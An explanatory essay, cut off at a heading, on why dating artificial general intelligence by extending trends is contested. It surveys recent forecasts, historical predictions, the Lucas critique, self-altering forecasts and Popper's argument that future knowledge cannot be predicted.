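# Why it is hard to put a date on artificial general intelligence by extending trends, and how forecasters have answered the objection

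## What a dated prediction of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Forecasters differ on how well it must do that work, at what price, and compared with which people. A related term, transformative AI, means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, however it works. A few narrow systems, each running one industry, might transform an economy without AGI. AGI might also change society relatively little for some years if it cost more to run than the people it replaced.

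A dated prediction is a claim that a defined AI milestone will arrive in or by a named year. Researchers and journalists have made such predictions since the 1950s. Many recent ones come from trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to estimate future values. Critics say this method treats a system as fixed when nearly everything in it is changing.

### The parts of a prediction

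To date a milestone by extending a trend, a forecaster needs to choose the milestone, a measure of progress, the rate at which the measure rises, and the threshold at which the milestone counts as reached. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has all four. Their milestone was the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The testing organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tracks this measure. Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months and Lifland every four and a half, while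 both had earlier estimated five and a half. Kokotajlo set the threshold at an 80% time horizon of one year, down from three years previously.

With these changes, and with data from newer models, Kokotajlo's central date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, although the milestone had not changed. He lowered the threshold because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That may be a good reason, but it is a judgement, not a reading from the chart. In August the same forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

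A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If it starts at *x*₀ and has doubling time *T*, then after time *t* it is *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). A time horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches eight hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. With a doubling time of five and a half months, it reaches only about 93 hours after three years. A quantity that doubles every four months triples in a little over six months, so on a plain exponential Kokotajlo's lower threshold would by itself bring his date forward by about half a year.

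### One forecast, several years

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in each of 2030 and 2031, and 4% in each of the ten years after that, with 5% left for later or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date with equal probability before and after it, falls in 2031, when the running total passes 50%. The spread can be given as a range, and here the middle half of the probability runs from 2029 to the end of 2036. A headline writer could honestly report this forecast as "2028", "2031" or "probably by 2036".

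In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The year in the title is a mode. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Anyone who reads the title as a median will therefore be off by a year for Kokotajlo and by several years for some of his colleagues.

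### What the current forecasts date

Forecasts published in 2026 put AGI, or something near it, between 2027 and the middle of the century. The least detailed is one of nine forecasts for the following twelve months in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). It reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight each describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable when an AI agent's purchase is disputed.

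That is odd, because the report grades its forecasts in public every year. Under the grading rules of the State of AI Report (2026), a prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" has only the deadline. The previous year's list included a forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents, while spending on AI-agent advertising reached $5 billion. The report could mark this forecast a miss because it gave specific figures, and neither had been established. A 2018 prediction that deep learning would go on dominating discussion without major alternatives was harder to grade. A year later, the report gave it a partial mark and said it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

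The ninth forecast has some evidence of speed behind it. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026), the investor who leads the project, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This share could be used to measure the rate of progress. But the forecast does not specify what share would mean that AGI had arrived, and Benaich writes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

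When a prediction lacks a precise definition, outsiders sometimes supply one. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make that prediction more exact before it could be tested, and gave the resulting version about a 6% chance at the time. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but regrets that the company didn't also name intermediate steps.

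Two other forecasts from 2026 include definitions. The AI Futures Project published one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The other appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls specialists and superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments).

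| Forecast | What it dates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
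| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour; it counts once most of the panel agree that it exists | Experts' median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065; superforecasters' median 2047. Both assume that it happens before 2100, which each group thinks 80% likely |

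Much of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 comes from dating different milestones. An AI system that a laboratory prefers to its human researchers could still be bad at tax law, unavailable to buy and very expensive. LEAP's definition requires a system to have broad abilities and be sold at a limited price, and it then requires a vote. That definition is not quite consistent, since the main text of the Institute's summary requires only 90th-percentile performance, while a footnote refers to beating "top human performance".

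The wording of a question can move a predicted date by decades, even when the same people are answering. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Different framings of the same milestone shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do, its use in practice, and the transformation of society, three targets that forecasters tend to conflate. They define AGI by what a system can do, as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

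Definitions do not explain all the differences between the forecasts in the table, though. TED-AI demands at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI, since it is compared with top experts. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it around an even chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their version a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. To reconcile the two, LEAP's price limit and slow vote would have to add more than a decade. Some of the difference may reflect newer information, because LEAP's panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures Project had seen six more months of progress. The rest looks like real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about timing.

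### Dates since 1950

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest dated predictions. He expected that by 2000 a machine would pass his test about 30% of the time. In that test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing's prediction is more specific than "AGI 2027" because it gives an event, a threshold and a deadline, so anyone could check it in 2000.

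In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, the summer meeting from which the field takes its name, proposed that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance on machine intelligence in a couple of months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal wildly inaccurate but argue that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whose attacks antagonised the field, proved far more accurate, even though every reasonable sign of credibility favoured the organisers.

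*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) classifies 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute collected from the literature. It divides them into four types. The first, timelines and outcome predictions, covers when a milestone will arrive. Scenarios describe what will follow if some condition holds, and plans are claims that a particular project would succeed if someone tried it. The fourth type covers obstacles, impossibility arguments and general remarks about the field. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave timelines.

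The paper also sorts prediction methods. A causal model works forward from known facts. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining what drives it, and the paper's example of a successful one is Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view places AI in a group of cases that seem to follow the same pattern. Other predictions depend on philosophical argument, on an expert's authority, or on the authority of someone who is not an expert. Many forecasters mixed these methods. A surprisingly large number built no model and did not break the problem into smaller pieces. The paper's examples of predictions based on feeling alone include an unpublished manuscript by Armstrong himself. Another common argument was "Moore's law hence AI", which held that computers would reach some number of operations per second comparable to the brain's and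 AI would follow. Such predictions had a measure, a rate and a threshold, but often included no argument that a machine at the threshold would have reached the milestone.

To compare the 95 timelines, Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned 50% probability, or the median expert's prediction where a source reported several. If a forecaster gave a date only for AI below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged, reasoning that such cases were few and about evenly split between the two. He used his judgement to interpret phrases like "within thirty years". The procedure is reasonable, but it treats different milestones as the same one, so some of the scatter in the resulting dates must come from differing definitions.

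The predictions varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven predictions, three of them by experts, were for dates beyond 2100. In the paper's summary, the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. The counts use a band of 16 to 25 years, which contains 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. The pair also tested a popular joke, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its expected end.

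Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do poorly. Research on expertise finds good judgement where the subject is stable, the task repeats and feedback comes quickly, and predicting when AI will arrive meets none of these conditions. Their data fit that expectation but don't quite prove it. About two thirds of the experts chose a distance other than 16 to 25 years, the comparison with non-experts relied on similar-looking graphs of small samples, and Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence. Two groups can also predict similar distances and differ in accuracy, which nobody could measure while most of the dates lay in the future. Choosing a common distance doesn't make a prediction wrong either. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2026 to 2035, which includes the earliest dates in the table above.

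## The objection that deadlines treat a changing system as fixed

A forecaster who extends a trend to a particular year assumes that whatever produced the trend will go on producing it at the same pace. Critics reply that the pace of AI progress comes from many things at once, that these things keep changing, and that a line on a chart leaves all of this out. In full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

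1. To name a date by extending a trend, a forecaster needs a steady rate of progress, or at least a rate that changes in a known way.
2. The rate of AI progress is the joint result of many causes, including chips, money, data, algorithms, researchers, customers' demand and the law.
3. These causes change, and they respond to one another. Investors put in more money when models improve, for example, and legislators may act when models alarm them.
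4. One of the causes is human invention, and nobody knows today what people will invent later.
5. So nobody has good grounds for naming a date.

Writers with different targets have each made part of this argument. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of an equivalent from scratch. He thought science would have to accelerate massively to reach enough understanding by 2045. On this view, faster chips are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. But AI laboratories have since made a lot of progress without a detailed theory of the brain, so a critic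 can also misjudge which causes matter.

Other writers focus on the need for new ideas. The online post *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that a very strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas. It questions what justifies expecting AI to keep succeeding at more and more creative tasks just because it has done so up to now. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a "conceptual AGI" view, in which people first make AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, such as search or gradient descent (adjusting a system in small steps that reduce its error). Such ideas depend on rare thinkers, and many have to come one after another. The view leaves open whether people already have enough of these ideas. The writer thinks they don't, but "not super strongly".

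### Static and dynamic analysis in economics

The label "static analysis" fits the objection because of how economists use "static". In comparative statics, an economist changes one condition and compares the market before and after. Suppose buyers want *a* − *bP* tonnes of wheat at price *P*, and farmers supply *c* + *dP*. The two amounts match at the price (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*). If a bad harvest lowers *c* by 10, and *b* and *d* are both 1, the price rises by 5. Price and quantity both change, but *b* and *d*, which describe how buyers and farmers react to price, stay the same. The calculation also doesn't show how long the market takes to reach the new price.

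On a trend line, the measure of progress changes from year to year, so the forecast isn't static in quite this way, but the rule by which the measure changes stays fixed.

American budget officials have long argued over how much of a changing system an estimate should include. The Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2020) gives the example of a cut in the tax on wages. A conventional estimate calculates the cost from total wages and the size of the cut, and generally leaves out any effect on the wider economy. Gullo, in *Dynamic Analysis at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office*, explains that the office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, does normally allow for some reactions, such as more people claiming a benefit. Dynamic analysis adds reactions that change the economy's total output, such as people working more or firms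 investing more, and estimates how those changes affect the budget.

Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis* explains that officials produce a dynamic score by starting with the conventional estimate, using economic models to find the effects on the economy, and working out how those effects change the budget. They have to combine the results of several models into one set of figures. According to Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget*, supporters think that dynamic estimates are more accurate and that leaving out growth biases Congress against policies that encourage it, while opponents think the feedback is too uncertain to rely on. A congressional resolution that required dynamic scores for major bills made some allowance for this uncertainty. As CBO described it, the office had to provide figures for the first ten years,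 but only a qualitative assessment for the next twenty, and only when practicable.

Accounting for feedback can raise or lower an estimate. CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* reports that the Congressional Budget Office put the ten-year cost of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, at $3.0 trillion without economic feedback and $3.4 trillion with it, including interest in both cases. Feedback raised the total, though advocates of tax cuts often expect growth to recover part of the cost. It lowered deficits before interest by $85 billion but raised interest costs by $517 billion.

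### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made a more basic complaint in 1976. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticised models of the form *y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ), where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy and other outside forces, *θ* is a set of numbers describing how people behave, and *ε* is a random shock. Economists estimated *θ* from past data, then used that estimate to predict the effects of a different policy. But *θ* comes from people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect policy to be. When the policy changes, *θ* changes too, and the old estimate no longer applies.

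His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the relation in which high inflation goes with low unemployment and high output. In his version, sellers can see the price of what they sell but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes this for stronger demand for their own goods and produces more. Output then equals its normal level plus *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation). Suppose *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation because it has averaged 2% for years. Output will be 1% above normal in any year when inflation reaches 4%, and an economist who fits a line to the data will find a stable trade-off. But if the government tries to use that trade-off by keeping inflation at 4% for good, sellers come to expect 4% and output falls back to normal.

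The error can be large, and it can go in either direction. Lucas also compared a tax credit for business investment that firms expect to be permanent with a frequent but short-lived one, which gives them a reason to invest before it ends. On his figures, the temporary credit had about seven times the effect. The ratio was about 4.5 in a case he considered more realistic, where the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one. He concluded that an existing estimate, which implicitly assumed a permanent credit, might be several times too low.

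Lucas aimed this at people who use models to compare policies. He accepted that the same models forecast well over short periods, where he thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance". Forecasters stayed accurate by re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, much as Kokotajlo did when he shortened his doubling time. But Lucas warned that over longer periods, ignoring the systematic reasons why *θ* drifts would lead to large and unpredictable errors. A model that has been accurate for several quarters can therefore still forecast the next decade poorly.

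Lucas's argument applies directly to the causes of AI progress that depend on expectations, such as investment, hiring, chip orders and new laws. It applies less clearly to discovery, though AI forecasters have to account for changes in both. In a footnote, he separated out technological change, which he thought probably behaves like a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the one before.

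Lucas thought economists could still forecast by estimating how *θ* varies with the rule a government follows, and he expected this to work when people know and understand the rule. To do the same for AI, a forecaster would need past cases in which spending or law changed greatly and the effect on progress was visible, but there are few. Sarma and colleagues point out that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade, while the largest technology firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

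### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

An AGI forecast can itself affect progress. An early date may attract money and talent, and may also persuade a government to intervene. A late date may discourage investors or make people complacent. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and note that the firms investing the most are often the ones announcing the earliest dates, so forecasts and spending reinforce each other. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* includes the related worry that publishing probabilities contributes to information cascades, in which people adopt one another's estimates.

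If a published forecast changes the outcome, it isn't obvious that any published forecast could be right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that one can be, under certain conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises the proof in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If *P* is the published prediction and *R*(*P*) is what happens once people have reacted to it, a correct prediction is a value of *P* for which *R*(*P*) = *P*. At least one exists if *R* is bounded, meaning that outcomes stay within limits, and continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with published dates along the bottom and actual dates up the side, covering the same span of years, *R* is then an unbroken curve that runs from the left edge to the right without leaving the square. It has to meet the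 diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published date and the actual date are the same.

Suppose a forecaster privately expects AGI at the start of 2040 if everyone goes on expecting it in 2045. For each year by which her published date *P* comes before 2045, investors speed up the work enough to bring AGI forward by six months, so AGI arrives at *R*(*P*) = 2040 − ½(2045 − *P*). If she publishes her private estimate of 2040, AGI arrives in the middle of 2037 and she is wrong. If she publishes 2035, she is right. If early dates instead led to restraint that delayed AGI by the same amount, *R*(*P*) would be 2040 + ½(2045 − *P*), and the correct date to publish would be late in 2041.

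If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly when the forecast date crosses some threshold, there may be no correct date. Suppose a government bans large training runs if the published date is earlier than 2035, which delays AGI until 2050. Otherwise it does nothing, and AGI arrives in 2030. Every published date would then be wrong. Such an abrupt change is plausible because a legislature either passes a law or doesn't.

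Even when a correct prediction exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it, because she needs to know *R*, which includes how much people will believe her. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of the model to farm prices, in which an imperfect public forecast keeps the market from ever settling. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani refuted the claim that a public prediction must defeat itself, but they did not give forecasters a usable method.

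The outcome also depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible. AI companies look partly like trackers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that some may be spending because they fear falling behind a rival, not because they have concluded transformative AI is close.

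Reflexivity also makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), which is motivated by the inflation forecasts in the US Federal Reserve's Greenbook, proves that a biased forecast can be the best one available when the forecaster is unsure how policymakers will respond, even if she cares only about keeping her squared errors small. Likewise, a sound warning about AGI that prompted a slowdown would later look like a false alarm. The AI Futures Project partly guards against this by making its 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, but that condition doesn't account for the money the forecast might attract.

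### A strong version and a weak version

The conclusion that nobody has good grounds for naming a date can mean that nobody can forecast the arrival of AGI at all or, in a weaker version, that nobody can defend a single date without a wide range around it.

The strong version depends on the premise about invention, and requires the timing of inventions to be as unpredictable as their content. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, but a forecaster of AGI needs only to estimate when people will find the missing ideas, not to describe them. The strong version also assumes that every forecast needs a steady rate, which is false. Suppose AGI required ten more doublings of some measure, and the doubling time could be anything from three months to a year. The wait would be between two and a half and ten years, a wide range but still useful to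 someone planning a career or a power station.

The strong version of the objection, that nobody can forecast AGI, undermines late forecasts as well as early ones. If it is true, Allen had no grounds for ruling out AGI by 2045, and nobody today has grounds for saying it is at least thirty years away. Most people who press the objection want to keep a belief of this kind.

The weak version of the objection assumes only that the rate of progress depends on several causes, that these causes change, and that nobody knows by how much. It would hold even if every important idea about AI had already been found, though unforeseen inventions and reactions to forecasts both widen the range of possible dates. This version is very hard to deny, and it is a strong objection to a single date such as "AGI 2027". If a forecaster publishes a spread of probabilities instead, the dispute is about whether the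 spread is wide enough. The objection can still be serious then, because forecasters often calculate the spread from a model that itself holds something fixed.

### Steady trends with changing causes

Even the weak version doesn't always hold, because the causes of a trend can change while its rate stays the same. Moore's law is the usual counterexample. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, has 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. Over that time, manufacturers replaced aluminium wiring with copper and flat transistors with ones that have raised fins. They also began printing circuits with light of less than a tenth of the earlier wavelength. An engineer in 1971 could not have listed these inventions, but a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have given roughly the right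 number of transistors.

A trend with several causes can be steadier than any one of them, partly because of arithmetic. When causes multiply, their growth rates approximately add. Suppose seven causes each contribute 10 percentage points of growth a year, with a typical variation of 5 points. If they vary independently, the total is 70 points with a typical variation of about 13 (5 × √7). Each cause then varies by half its average, but the total varies by less than a fifth. If the causes all rise and fall together, the total varies by 35 points, which is also half its average, so combining them adds no stability. The premise that the causes respond to one another can therefore support the objection or weaken it. The total becomes less steady if a shortage of money also drives away researchers and delays chip orders, but steadier if engineers respond to a chip shortage by working harder on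 algorithms.

The chip industry's response to Moore's law did a lot to keep the trend steady. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's observation became a shared plan, with the Semiconductor Industry Association using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence that trends continue by themselves, since thousands of engineers were working to keep this one going. AGI has no shared roadmap of that kind, although companies do race to match one another's models.

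Moore's law is also a favourable example, because people remember the trends that lasted. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Processor clock speeds rose alongside transistor counts for decades, then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s while the counts kept growing. Someone extending both trends in 2000 would have been right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speeds, and could not have known from the past data alone which trend would last.

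At least one trend in AI has stayed fairly steady while the field changed. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. During that time, researchers changed the main design of their models, and the leading work moved from universities to companies with far more money. But computing power is an input to AI development, and its steady growth doesn't establish that the models' abilities will rise at a steady rate or that AGI lies at any particular point on the trend line.

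### Which way the date moves

Changes to the system could make AGI arrive later or sooner, so the objection doesn't favour late dates over early ones. A shortage of electricity or a new law would delay AGI, while more investment, a better algorithm or AI systems that speed up AI research would bring it closer. A critic who thinks 2027 is too early therefore has to make a forecast too, by naming something that will slow progress and estimating by how much.

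Fixed assumptions have already led some AI forecasts to underestimate the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate for when there would be enough computing power for AGI was around 2050. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and later analyses using such models with updated trends have central estimates of around 2030. Those estimates could still be wrong, because the updated trends could slow down.

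In a review published by RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues accept much of the weak version of the objection. They say that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They largely make the same assumption themselves, that investment, scaling and improvement will persist, if at varying rates. They list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that could end these trends, but they do not work out what would then happen to the dates.

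Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust different signals about AGI timing are. They give "high" to trends in computing power and capital investment, and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give "medium" to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Predictions of specific years get "low", because they have no track record and shift a great deal with small changes in assumptions. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. By that standard, the "high" for investment seems generous, because they warn that company forecasts and company spending influence each other. The "high" for the movement towards earlier dates has a similar weakness, because they also note that forecasters and laboratories share social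 networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

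## Whether future inventions can be predicted

The best-known argument that nobody can foresee future knowledge is in Karl Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social scientists can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict its course. Marxism was his main example. Popper had criticized historicism as a poor method since the 1930s, but he now thought he could refute it by logic alone. If his argument succeeds against Marxism, it may also apply to forecasts that date AGI by extending a trend.

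### Popper's argument

Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in full. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
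5. So historicists have an aim that they cannot achieve.

Popper called the second step decisive and gave a short reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this wasn't a proof, and published a longer argument in *The Open Universe* in 1982. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he meant the longer argument to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would have to do all the work leading to a result before it could announce it, and by then the result would no longer be in the future. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of scientists.

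Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. Turing published a prediction about the machines of the year 2000 at around the same time, so he doesn't seem to have thought that the limit ruled out such forecasts.

Popper didn't rule out all predictions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he distinguished a conditional prediction, "if X happens, Y will happen", from an unconditional prophecy, "Y will happen". Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can say unconditionally when the next eclipse will occur, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which human society is not. Economists can still predict what will follow under stated conditions. Popper said that his argument rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.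 AGI seems to fall well within the argument's scope, since building it is largely a matter of finding out how.

### The wheel and the machine

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* that Masrani quotes. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept, because predicting it requires working out the concept.

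The story works because "wheel" is the name of a design. If the man had said that someone would soon find an easier way to move heavy stones, he might have been right without inventing anything. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. "AGI" also describes what a machine could do without specifying its design. Under MacIntyre's argument, therefore, a forecaster cannot fully describe a missing idea, but she can still predict that someone will have it.

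In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. An AGI date is prophecy in this sense if it depends on ideas that nobody has had, and Deutsch believes it does. As Velthoven and Marcus (2024) report in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, he thinks AGI is possible but first requires a breakthrough in philosophy to explain how people come up with explanations and criticise them. He compares building AGI without that understanding to making skyscrapers taller in the hope that they will fly.

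Followers of Deutsch have used this argument against *AI 2027*. They say the scenario extends current trends to predict the growth of knowledge, the one thing nobody can extrapolate. They also reject the defence that the scenario may be wrong only about timing, because it still treats AGI as inevitable. The online post *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem* applies the argument to dates, holding that any prediction about AGI has to leave a gap for human discovery, and that nobody can know even approximately how large the gap is before the discovery.

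If nobody can know the content of future ideas, it is difficult to see how Deutsch can know that AGI requires a new one, or that it will come from philosophy. Velthoven and Marcus, who share his view, wrote in 2024 that AI does not formulate new scientific explanations. A proof isn't quite an explanation in Deutsch's sense, but the wave of AI mathematics in 2026, which most forecasters did not foresee, makes it harder to distinguish current AI from AGI on that basis.

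Ideas nobody has had yet can also make artificial general intelligence arrive earlier than forecast. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a set of critical notes on one of Deutsch's talks, points out that his own argument implies that people who predict technology from today's ideas can underestimate progress.

### Laws, trends and the climate

Masrani was defending Popper against longtermists, who believe that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. One of them, Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had offered climate policy as a counterexample. How much harm warming does by 2100 will depend on technological, social and economic changes, which seem to be the kind Popper said nobody can predict. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the climate. Daniel argued that dangerous AI may be harder to predict than the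 climate, but that the two problems differ only in degree.

Masrani replies that climate forecasts differ from AI forecasts because they rest on laws rather than trends. A law holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061, and climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect. But a trend may stop at any time, which is why a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. On this view, people who predict AGI from Moore's law have mistaken a trend for a law, as Popper thought the Marxists had done.

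The distinction is sound, but climate forecasts depend on both physics and future inventions. For a given concentration of carbon dioxide, physics implies eventual warming of about *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where *C* is the concentration in parts per million, 280 is its preindustrial level, and *S* is the warming caused by each doubling. With *S* at 3°C, a common central estimate, the planet warms by about 2°C if the concentration settles at 450 and by about 4°C if it settles at 700. The future concentration depends partly on how cheap solar panels and batteries become, and that depends on inventions.

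Masrani partly concedes this. He doubts long-range climate models too, and cites a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought the models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. This makes his position more consistent but removes much of the contrast he needed. Climate scientists answer the objection better by publishing several forecasts, each conditional on a path for emissions. Popper allowed conditional predictions, and people forecasting AI can make them too. The condition has to be something other people can check, such as how much computing power companies will buy. "If progress continues at this rate" isn't much help, because it assumes the disputed inventions will be made.

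How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. The longtermist estimates that Masrani attacks cover at least a million years, and he says he objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far, which a forecast for 2028 doesn't do. Yet he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. That goes further than his argument supports, because if discovery is unpredictable, someone might have the missing idea next week.

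His best evidence on how far ahead people can predict comes from forecasters' records. He quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, as saying there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. If this also holds for technology, a confident forecast of artificial general intelligence in 2050 is harder to justify than one for 2028.

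### Whether the proof is valid

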